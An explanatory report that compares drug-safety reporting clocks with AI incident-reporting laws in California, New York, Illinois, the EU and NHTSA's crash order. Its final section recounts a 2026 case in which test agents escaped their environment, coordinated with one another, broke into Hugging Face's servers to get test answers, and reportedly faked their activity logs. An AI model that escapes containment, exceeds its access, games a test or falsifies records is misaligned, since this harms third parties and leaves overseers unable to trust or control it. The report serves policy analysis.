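# Two-clock reporting of AI incidents: fast notice for serious events, periodic reports for minor ones, and where to draw the line

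## Two reporting clocks and the drug-safety rules they come from

Incident reporting means telling an outside body when a product or operation has caused harm or come close to it. Airlines, hospitals, drug companies and nuclear plants have had such arrangements for decades. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents. These laws apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

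Under two-clock reporting, each serious incident requires an expedited report to the regulator within days, sometimes hours, while lesser incidents are grouped into a periodic report every quarter or year. The seriousness threshold determines which incidents need an expedited report. Drug safety is the most developed example, and some proposals for AI draw on it. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue for adverse event reporting of the kind long used in healthcare and transport, because many risks of frontier AI depend on context and may appear only after release.

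### What each clock is for

The fast clock exists so that regulators and companies can act before another patient is harmed. An annual report would come too late for that. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place a drug trial on "clinical hold", by telephone if necessary. Under the regulations in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal rules, a hold on a running trial stops recruitment, and patients already in the trial should come off the drug unless the FDA permits otherwise for their safety. The agency then has up to 30 days to send its written reasons. If the company behind the trial determines that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the studies concerned within five working days.

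The slow clock lets people learn from minor events by looking at them together. Nobody needs to act on one mild headache. But if 40 of 200 patients on a drug have headaches, compared with 10 of 200 on a placebo, that is a finding about the drug.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw a related distinction between two purposes of reporting: learning from incidents and accountability, which means imposing penalties or ordering fixes. They compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory reporting in these industries generally covers serious harm, while reporting of events that harmed nobody tends to be voluntary. Systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals call for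 opposite designs, since people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer their mistakes.

Aviation separates voluntary reporting from enforcement. The Federal Aviation Administration handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the reporters' identities, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railways copied it, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because AI companies compete hard and already disclose little. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in hospitals missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends a mix of mandatory reports, voluntary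 reports and reports from the public.

There is better evidence for mandatory reporting, though most of it comes from cybersecurity. One study in Wei and Heim's review found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice. The same study found that the law's wording matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

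Drug companies must report on both clocks to the same regulator, which can also halt their trials. The drug rules ease this tension a little by not treating a report as an admission that the drug caused the event, and the company may deny that it did. An AI rule on the same pattern would create the same tension, since a developer would report its minor failures to the body that can punish it for major ones.

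### Near misses, and why minor events outnumber grave ones

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a nurse takes the wrong vial from the shelf, but a colleague notices before the injection. Wei and Heim trace such events back to a hazard, a flaw in the system such as two drugs in look-alike vials. When the flaw meets real conditions, it can lead to an incident, which is a near miss if luck or a safeguard prevents harm and a harm event otherwise. Grave harm usually requires several things to go wrong together (similar vials, a hurried nurse, no second check, a patient who cannot tolerate the drug), so most such sequences do not lead to it.

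Hospital figures support this. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. Harmless incidents therefore outnumbered harmful ones by little more than four to one, whereas another estimate in their review puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. Part of the gap may arise because the first study covers only incidents that staff chose to report, and staff have less reason to report an event that hurt nobody. Neither figure comes from AI, and Wei and Heim apply them to AI only on the condition that its incidents occur in similar proportions.

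Still, even at the lower ratio, one clock is not enough. If a hospital had to telephone a regulator about each of a thousand incidents, the handful with major harm would wait in a queue with more than 990 others. If it reported all thousand at the end of the year, nobody could act on that handful in time. The harmless events are still worth collecting, because look-alike vials that cause a near miss can later kill someone. Wei and Heim cite evidence that fewer near misses can mean fewer harm events, and they report a consensus among researchers that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

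### From the trial doctor to the FDA

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States files an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the FDA. The company is the trial's sponsor, and the doctors who give the drug and look after the participants are the investigators. Investigators report safety information to the sponsor, and the sponsor reports to the FDA, with a different deadline for each step.

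Under Section 312.64 in eCFR, the investigator must immediately report any serious adverse event to the sponsor, even if the investigator blames something other than the drug or the sponsor already knows about that type of reaction. The investigator must also say whether the drug could reasonably have been the cause. The investigator records nonserious events and reports them more slowly, on the timetable in the trial's protocol. Events that the trial is designed to count, such as deaths in a study of survival, are also reported according to the protocol, unless evidence suggests that the drug caused them. For example, the investigator would immediately report a death from anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction.

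The sponsor then decides what to report quickly to the FDA. Under section 312.32, as it stood in July 2026 in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the sponsor must report a serious and unexpected suspected reaction as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after determining that it qualifies. For an unexpected suspected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, the limit is 7 calendar days, counted from when the sponsor first receives the information rather than from that determination. The 15-day report also goes to every investigator who is giving the drug, since they too have patients to protect. In it, the sponsor must identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them.

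Under the drug-trial rules, doctors must report serious events immediately to the company sponsoring the trial. Short accounts of drug safety often misstate this as a duty on sponsors to report immediately to the regulator. The sponsor must review the case promptly, but its 15 days to tell the FDA begin only once it has decided that the case qualifies. The deadline includes the time spent on that decision only for fatal or life-threatening reactions, which the sponsor must report within 7 days. Even on the fast clock, the FDA receives cases that the sponsor has already filtered and begun to analyse. Anyone who cites drug trials as the precedent for instant notice to an AI regulator is therefore asking for something stricter than the drug rule.

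The quick notice need not be complete, however. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), a guideline that regulators and industry in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on, asks for notice of alarming cases within 7 days and as full a report as possible within 8 more days. It asks for quick notice because such a case may lead a regulator to consider suspending or limiting the trials.

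Everything else goes in the annual report, which section 312.33 requires within 60 days of the anniversary of the date the IND took effect. In this short report, the sponsor must summarise the most frequent and most serious adverse experiences by body system, along with the year's expedited reports. The sponsor must also list each participant who died, with the cause, and each who dropped out in association with an adverse experience, whether or not anyone thought the drug caused it. The report also states how many people have entered each study, which readers need to interpret the number of adverse experiences. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Application Annual Reporting* (2022) proposed replacing this report with an annual safety update closer to the international format, but the regulation in force in mid-2026 still contained the older version.

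### The three tests

Before sending an expedited report on a single case, a sponsor must determine that the event is serious, that it is unexpected, and that there is evidence to suggest the drug caused it. The FDA's current guidance, *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), interprets these terms, and Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*, quotes the agency as requiring all three conditions.

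An event is serious if, in the view of either the investigator or the sponsor, it results in one of these outcomes:

- death
- a life-threatening event, meaning one that puts the patient at immediate risk of death
- admission to hospital, or a longer stay for someone already there
- a persistent or significant incapacity, or a substantial disruption of normal life
- a birth defect

An event outside this list may still count as serious if, in medical judgement, it puts the patient in danger and may need treatment to prevent one of the listed outcomes. Examples in the eCFR text include convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay and the development of drug dependency.

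Severity is the intensity of an event, while seriousness depends on its outcome or on what doctors had to do about it. FDA guidance distinguishes the two because the duty to report depends on seriousness alone. A mild stroke that puts someone in hospital is therefore serious, while a severe headache that passes by evening is not.

The definition also leaves out most near misses. A reaction counts as life-threatening only if the patient was at risk of death from the event as it happened, not if a more severe form might have been fatal. For drugs already on the market, FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026) notes that some jurisdictions may require a report on a medication error that someone caught before it reached a patient. But the drug definition of "serious" itself offers little to copy for an AI rule meant to cover near misses.

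Before approval, a reaction is unexpected if the investigator brochure, the sponsor's summary of what it knows about the drug, does not list it or lists it only in a milder or vaguer form. If the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue dies, the event is unexpected. A reaction the brochure does not mention for this drug is unexpected even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it or related drugs cause it. According to FDA guidance, the purpose is to bring new information to people's attention. The same reaction can therefore need an expedited report at first and go into the annual report once the sponsor has amended the brochure to cover it.

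The causation test requires more than coincidence but less than proof. The eCFR lists three kinds of sufficient evidence. A single case is enough when the event is rare and known as a typical effect of drugs, as with some liver injuries. One or more cases may be enough when the event is not commonly linked to drugs but is otherwise rare in the people taking this one, such as a torn tendon. For events that the patients' illness often causes anyway, the sponsor must compare groups and show that the event is more frequent in those who received the drug.

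The fast clock also applies to evidence beyond single cases. The sponsor has the same 15 days to report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction that the brochure or protocol already lists, or a finding from animal tests or other studies that suggests a significant risk to people. A pattern can therefore require a fast report even when none of the individual cases would.

### Three events from one trial

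Suppose a company is testing an arthritis tablet on 400 people. The investigator's brochure lists three reactions: headache, raised liver enzymes, and vomiting that sometimes leads to a night in hospital on a drip.

One participant has a headache so bad that she leaves work and lies in a dark room until the next morning. The headache is severe but not serious. Her doctor records it and reports it to the sponsor on the protocol's timetable. The FDA will see it only as part of a total in the annual report, if at all.

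Another participant vomits for two days and spends a night in hospital. The admission makes the event serious, so his doctor reports it to the sponsor immediately. The tablet is the likely cause, but the brochure already lists this reaction at this severity, so the sponsor includes the case in its annual summary and sends no expedited report. If ten participants were hospitalized with this reaction in a month when the brochure suggested there would be one, the sponsor would probably have to report the increase within 15 days.

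A third participant develops liver failure and is close to death. The brochure mentions only raised enzymes, so the event is unexpected. Liver injury of this kind is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, so one case is enough evidence to suspect the tablet. The sponsor has 7 days from first receiving the news to file an expedited report. If the participant had instead nearly died in a car crash with no known link to the tablet, his doctor would still have told the sponsor immediately, but the sponsor would not have had to file an expedited report.

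People tend to misclassify the night in hospital. It is serious by law, but it goes on the slow clock because the FDA already knows that the drug can have this effect. A rule based only on harm would put it on the fast clock. Even reports that pass all three tests may not prove useful to the FDA.

### After approval, and in Europe

Once the FDA approves a drug, a different section, 314.80, applies (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*). The European Union has its own deadlines for marketed medicines. FDAnews' *Management, Reporting Timelines For Adverse Reactions Spelled Out* (2012) summarised them when the present system came in.

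| | US, during a trial | US, after approval | EU, after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on the fast clock | Serious, unexpected, suspected reactions | Serious, unexpected events | Serious suspected reactions, expected or not |
| Company's deadline | 15 days from its determination; 7 days from first receipt if fatal or life-threatening | 15 days from first receipt | 15 days |
| The rest | Annual report | Quarterly reports for three years, then annual | Nonserious reactions within 90 days |

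The American rule changes once a drug is approved. The company must report a serious and unexpected event whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible; the causation test applies only to events from formal studies. The 7-day deadline is dropped, which makes sense because there is no longer a trial for the regulator to suspend. Periodic reports increase to quarterly while the drug is new to the market, and the FDA can reinstate that schedule later, for example after it approves a major change. The reports also become more detailed. Under eCFR, the company must supply an individual record of every remaining case, an analysis of its expedited reports for the period, and a history of its responses to adverse events, such as changing the label or starting a study.

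The European fast clock covers more cases because it applies whether or not the reaction was expected. The night in hospital from the arthritis example would have to be reported within 15 days. The 90-day limit differs somewhat from the American slow clock because it is a longer deadline for each case rather than a date when a batch of reports is due. National authorities that receive reports directly from patients or doctors must send them to the EU's central database within the same 15 and 90 days.

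### What drug trials have and AI often lacks

All of these rules assume that someone can identify who was harmed. In a trial, the participants are on a list. Even after approval, FDA guidance requires an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an event before a case can go to a regulator. An age or a set of initials is enough to identify the patient. A report that "twenty patients experienced" a reaction is not a case until the company can tie the reaction to a specific patient. A username alone does not show that there is a real patient, and an AI developer often has only an account name and a transcript.

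A trial also has a doctor. Under the eCFR, an investigator may give the drug only to people supervised by the investigator or a responsible colleague, and must keep a case history for each of them. When something goes wrong, someone with medical training can examine the patient, order tests and ask questions. Nobody examines a chatbot's user, and the harm may happen out of the developer's sight. Wei and Heim point out that knowledge of an AI incident may be scattered along a supply chain, with the company that built the product on the model better placed to hear about it than the company that trained the model. The developer may have a word-for-word record of the model's output, which is more than a doctor knows about a drug's effects inside a patient, but that record can end before the harm begins.

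A report on an approved drug also includes the dose, how often and on what dates the patient took it, and whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and came back when the patient resumed. Those details help show whether the drug caused the reaction. There is no agreed unit for measuring exposure to AI. It could be messages, hours, or the number of actions an AI agent took without a person checking them, and each would give a different rate of harm.

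The list of expected reactions may be the hardest thing to replace. A drug has a few approved uses and a brochure or label that lists its known effects. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses, and Gailmard and colleagues stress that many of its risks depend on the setting and may surface only after release. A developer can publish the failures it knows about, but "unexpected" has no settled meaning for an AI incident until developer and regulator accept the same list. Without that list, AI reporting can't use the test that keeps a known reaction, like the night in hospital, off the FDA's fast clock.

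## What AI developers must report now, and how fast

The laws that require AI developers to report incidents define a reportable incident mainly by its outcome, such as a death or a failure of critical infrastructure. None of them has anything like a drug's list of expected reactions, so a developer must report an incident even if the same fault has caused trouble before. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU has one rule for the most capable general-purpose models and another for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. A US rule on automated driving is a useful comparison because it has used two clocks since 2021.

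### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

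The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

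A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

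These definitions require very different amounts of harm. A single injury qualifies if it results from tampering with the weights or from loss of control. An unsupervised model that stole $900 million would probably not qualify, because it injured nobody and the loss is below $1 billion. Deception of the developer is the only category that requires no harm, so it is the closest the statute comes to covering near misses.

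The whistleblower chapter of the same act defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the reporting chapter does. Its definition also covers thefts of model weights that result only in property damage or loss.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be a police force or a public safety agency, and need not be the Office of Emergency Services.

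The report can be very short. The reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. Unlike a drug company, a developer reporting in California need not compare the new case with earlier ones. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

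Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, which must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may also designate an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule that developers can follow instead. Developers who followed it might send no incident reports to California.

Every frontier developer must report, but under AGORA's text only large ones face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller company with a model above the computing threshold would break the law by not reporting but would face no fine under this chapter.

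SB 53 also requires two regular reports, but neither has to cover minor incidents. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. These summaries need not list incidents that have happened. From January 1, 2027, the office must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents that developers or the public have already reported individually.

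California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The statute provides no such review of the definition of a critical safety incident.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the last amendment aligned some key definitions with California's but kept a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, covers the version signed in December 2025. It says the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and it describes the deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

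A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. It will issue annual public reports, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The office can also make regulations, so New York can add detail to the reporting duty without returning to the legislature. It is uncertain whether that power extends to requiring a new periodic report of minor incidents.

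Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also sets a 72-hour deadline. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the clock starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The developer need not have finished its investigation. The report must contain the same four items as California's and goes to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York.

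Illinois has also adopted California's requirements for regular reports. Large developers must send the emergency agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), a local news article written before the governor signed the bill, reports that state agencies will produce an anonymised, aggregated safety report from January 1, 2028.

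The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no counterpart in California or New York. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also mentions rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. An auditor with good access might find incidents that the developer failed to report. But the audit tests compliance with the law, so the auditor would have no grounds to object if the developer did not report a minor incident that the law does not cover.

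### The EU's duty and its Code of Practice

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
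- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, so it could cover a single user's death if a chatbot's medical advice contributed to it. SB 53 would cover that death only if it also involved tampering with the weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk.

Article 55 applies this definition to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status that the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty, which is to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities as appropriate. The Act sets no number of days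 here. Those come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance:

| Type of incident | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

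Developers must report a cybersecurity breach sooner than a death, so the deadlines don't depend only on how serious the harm is. This is probably because the damage from a power cut or a theft of model weights can spread while the authorities wait for a report, and quick notice gives them a chance to contain it. The breach category also goes beyond the outcomes listed in Article 3(49), since someone can steal a model's weights without hurting anyone.

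The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a developer that reasonably suspects its model of disrupting critical infrastructure. Developers who sign the Code must also monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and give users and other companies a way to report them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

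The initial report required by the Code covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and what the developer recommends the authorities do. The developer also notes anything it does not yet know. Updates follow every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns found in monitoring.

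The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines "resolved" in its glossary to mean that the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The 60 days therefore start when the developer adopts these measures.

The Code also allows a developer to group several similar incidents in one report if the report meets the deadline for the earliest. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its model has seriously harmed someone's health, and learns of six similar cases over the next ten days. It can put all seven in one report, due by March 16. Grouping means fewer reports when serious incidents come in clusters, but unlike periodic reporting, it doesn't cover incidents below the seriousness threshold.

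The Code requires a developer to include data on near misses in its report on a serious incident if it can reasonably assume they are connected. Near misses without a connected serious incident would not lead to an incident report, however many there were.

The Code is voluntary, so missing one of its deadlines does not by itself break the law. But a developer that took six weeks to report a death would still have to persuade the AI Office that the delay was not "undue". Under the Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, although the firm wonders whether that will be true in practice.

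### High-risk systems under Article 73

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act sets separate reporting rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety equipment. It matters to a frontier developer mainly if the developer sells such a system itself. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

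The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, a kind of deadline that few reporting rules set for regulators.

Under the Act's published timetable, Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance a year earlier, but it published only a draft, in September 2025. That November, it proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems. Anyone with such a system should confirm the current start date and the status of the guidance.

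### Automated driving: two clocks in use

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed, but the human driver has to stay attentive. The order applies if the system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

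Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five calendar days to report a crash on a public road if any of these occurred:

- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing, if the crash involved an automated driving system

A company can establish most of these facts without judging how serious the crash was. Even the hospital criterion depends on whether an ambulance or car took someone there for treatment, not on how badly that person was hurt. An allegation in a customer complaint, lawsuit or news report starts the five days, even if the company has not verified it.

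Companies have until the 15th of the following month to report less serious crashes. This slower deadline applies only to automated driving systems and only to crashes that damage property. A company must report a crash if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. Otherwise, it must still report the crash if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. It must therefore file a report when its robotaxi scrapes a bollard, but usually not when another car taps the robotaxi's bumper while it is stopped at a red light.

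The 2025 amendment made both tiers less demanding. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency dropped a one-day deadline, so reports of the most severe crashes are now due in five days. The agency also added the $1,000 test because thousands of earlier reports had shown that minor bumps were less likely to give it anything to act on. Companies no longer file a monthly report when they have no crash to report, or a scheduled update when nothing has changed. The changes took effect on June 16, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

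NHTSA expects about 110 companies to file 9,574 submissions a year. Of these, 6,514 are five-day reports (3,704 on driver assistance and 2,810 on automated driving), 2,615 are monthly reports, and 445 are updates. The driver assistance estimate matches what the agency has received under the revised rule.

More than twice as many crashes fall under the fast clock as under the slow one, the reverse of what one would expect from the hospital figures. This doesn't mean that severe crashes outnumber minor ones, because driver assistance has no slow tier and the order leaves out near misses and many small bumps. For automated driving alone, where both clocks apply, the numbers are almost equal.

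The monthly tier also differs from a drug company's periodic report, because companies file a separate form for each crash and do not have to group the crashes or look for patterns. The form has the same fields as a five-day report, and NHTSA estimates that either kind takes two hours to prepare, so companies get more time to file but do the same amount of work per report.

NHTSA also cannot calculate crash rates from these reports, because it does not require companies to state how far their vehicles travel. It warns that a company may report more crashes because it runs more vehicles, or because its vehicles send back better data. A manufacturer of driver assistance systems may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. In its 2026 notice, the agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says collecting mileage would change the order's focus.

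### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger for a fast report | Fast deadline | Periodic tier | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, usually quarterly; no minor incidents | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority for 24-hour notice | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
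| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Annual public report by the state; no batch of minor incidents | The state | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Regular summaries of internal-use risk assessments; no minor incidents | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
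| EU Article 55 and Code | Serious incident, including a suspected one | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | None; near-miss data only with a related serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | None | National market surveillance authority | Set by member states |
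| NHTSA order | Death, hospital treatment, vulnerable road user struck, air bag or, for automated driving, tow-away | 5 days | Monthly deadline for lesser automated-driving crashes | NHTSA | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series |

One theft can trigger several of these deadlines. Suppose that at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer discovers that someone has stolen a model's weights and that the theft led to one person's injury. If New York and Illinois follow California's definition on this point, the developer must report to both states by noon on Thursday. The EU report is due on Saturday, March 6, and California's on March 16. If the thief seems about to hurt someone else, Illinois and California each require notice by noon on Tuesday.

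Without the injury, the developer would still have to report the theft to the EU by Saturday, but the theft alone would not meet California's definition. Under the EU Code, regulators learn of an incident while there may still be time to prevent harm. California gives developers longer to report and usually requires a report only after harm has happened.

### Where minor incidents go

If a company's AI coding agent deletes a customer's test database and the customer restores it from a backup that afternoon, none of the frontier AI rules requires the developer to report it, either immediately or at the end of the quarter. But if a robotaxi does $300 of damage to a bollard, its operator has to report it by the middle of the next month.

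The frontier AI rules therefore set different deadlines for different serious incidents, as many as four under the EU Code, but have no regular route for reporting minor ones. A developer might still mention the deleted database in its summary of internal-use risks if the agent had been working for the developer's own staff, or in an EU report if the same fault later caused a serious incident. Whether a regulator hears about the failure would then depend on whom the agent was working for or what happened later, and neither route would let anyone count how often agents delete databases.

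California's legislature seems to have cared most about fast reporting. Its findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 stress prompt notice of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety, so that the government can respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. The findings also mention monitoring AI's effects after release, but the reporting duty that follows covers only critical safety incidents.

In the EU, periodic reporting might add less work for developers than it first appears. According to act legal, the Commission thinks signs of a coming serious incident are often scattered and easily lost by the time a developer learns of the incident. The Commission therefore expects developers to track and document relevant information continuously, before anything serious happens. A developer that does this properly will already have some of the material for a periodic report, though it would still have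 to sort and explain it.

Regulators have some reason to leave out minor incidents. NHTSA refused to add near misses to its order because of the extra burden, and its experience with small bumps suggests that some reports are not worth the effort. But the agency had collected reports for four years before it made that judgement, and AI regulators have no comparable record to help them decide which minor incidents they can safely ignore.

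## How the rules handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. Nobody is known to have died or been injured. But most reporting rules focus on death, injury and very large losses, so it was unclear whether developers had to tell a regulator.

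### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so, and it relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

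- Late May: an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, despite controls against both.
- July 5: OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal software service. The people in charge of the response did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May.
- July 8: OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. It restarted the tests, and agents regained internet access.
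- July 11 and 12: agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
- July 19: a security alert led OpenAI to investigate.
- July 20: OpenAI connected its agents to the breach.
- July 21: OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

The agents were looking for the answers to their test. About 1,200 of them found the message channel and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

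On July 16, Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems but not which model was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, had reported the attack to law enforcement, and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI had the model but did not yet know about the breach, so neither company could have filed a complete incident report until July 20.

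OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes. OpenAI's public statement of July 21 was preliminary. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and that it was contacting the owners directly. The public did not learn about the warning signs from May until August 26.

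### Why California did not require a report

Before the end of July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the breach was a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the breach had injured nobody and caused nothing close to $1 billion of damage. That left the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its own developer. An incident must meet all three elements of that definition to qualify.

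The rule requires that the model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. However, Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on an agent's intentions or on concealment. The agents might simply have used every means available to solve the task, and as of July, no public account showed whether they had tried to hide their actions.

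Better evidence on this point came on August 26, when METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception than finding a way around a network restriction.

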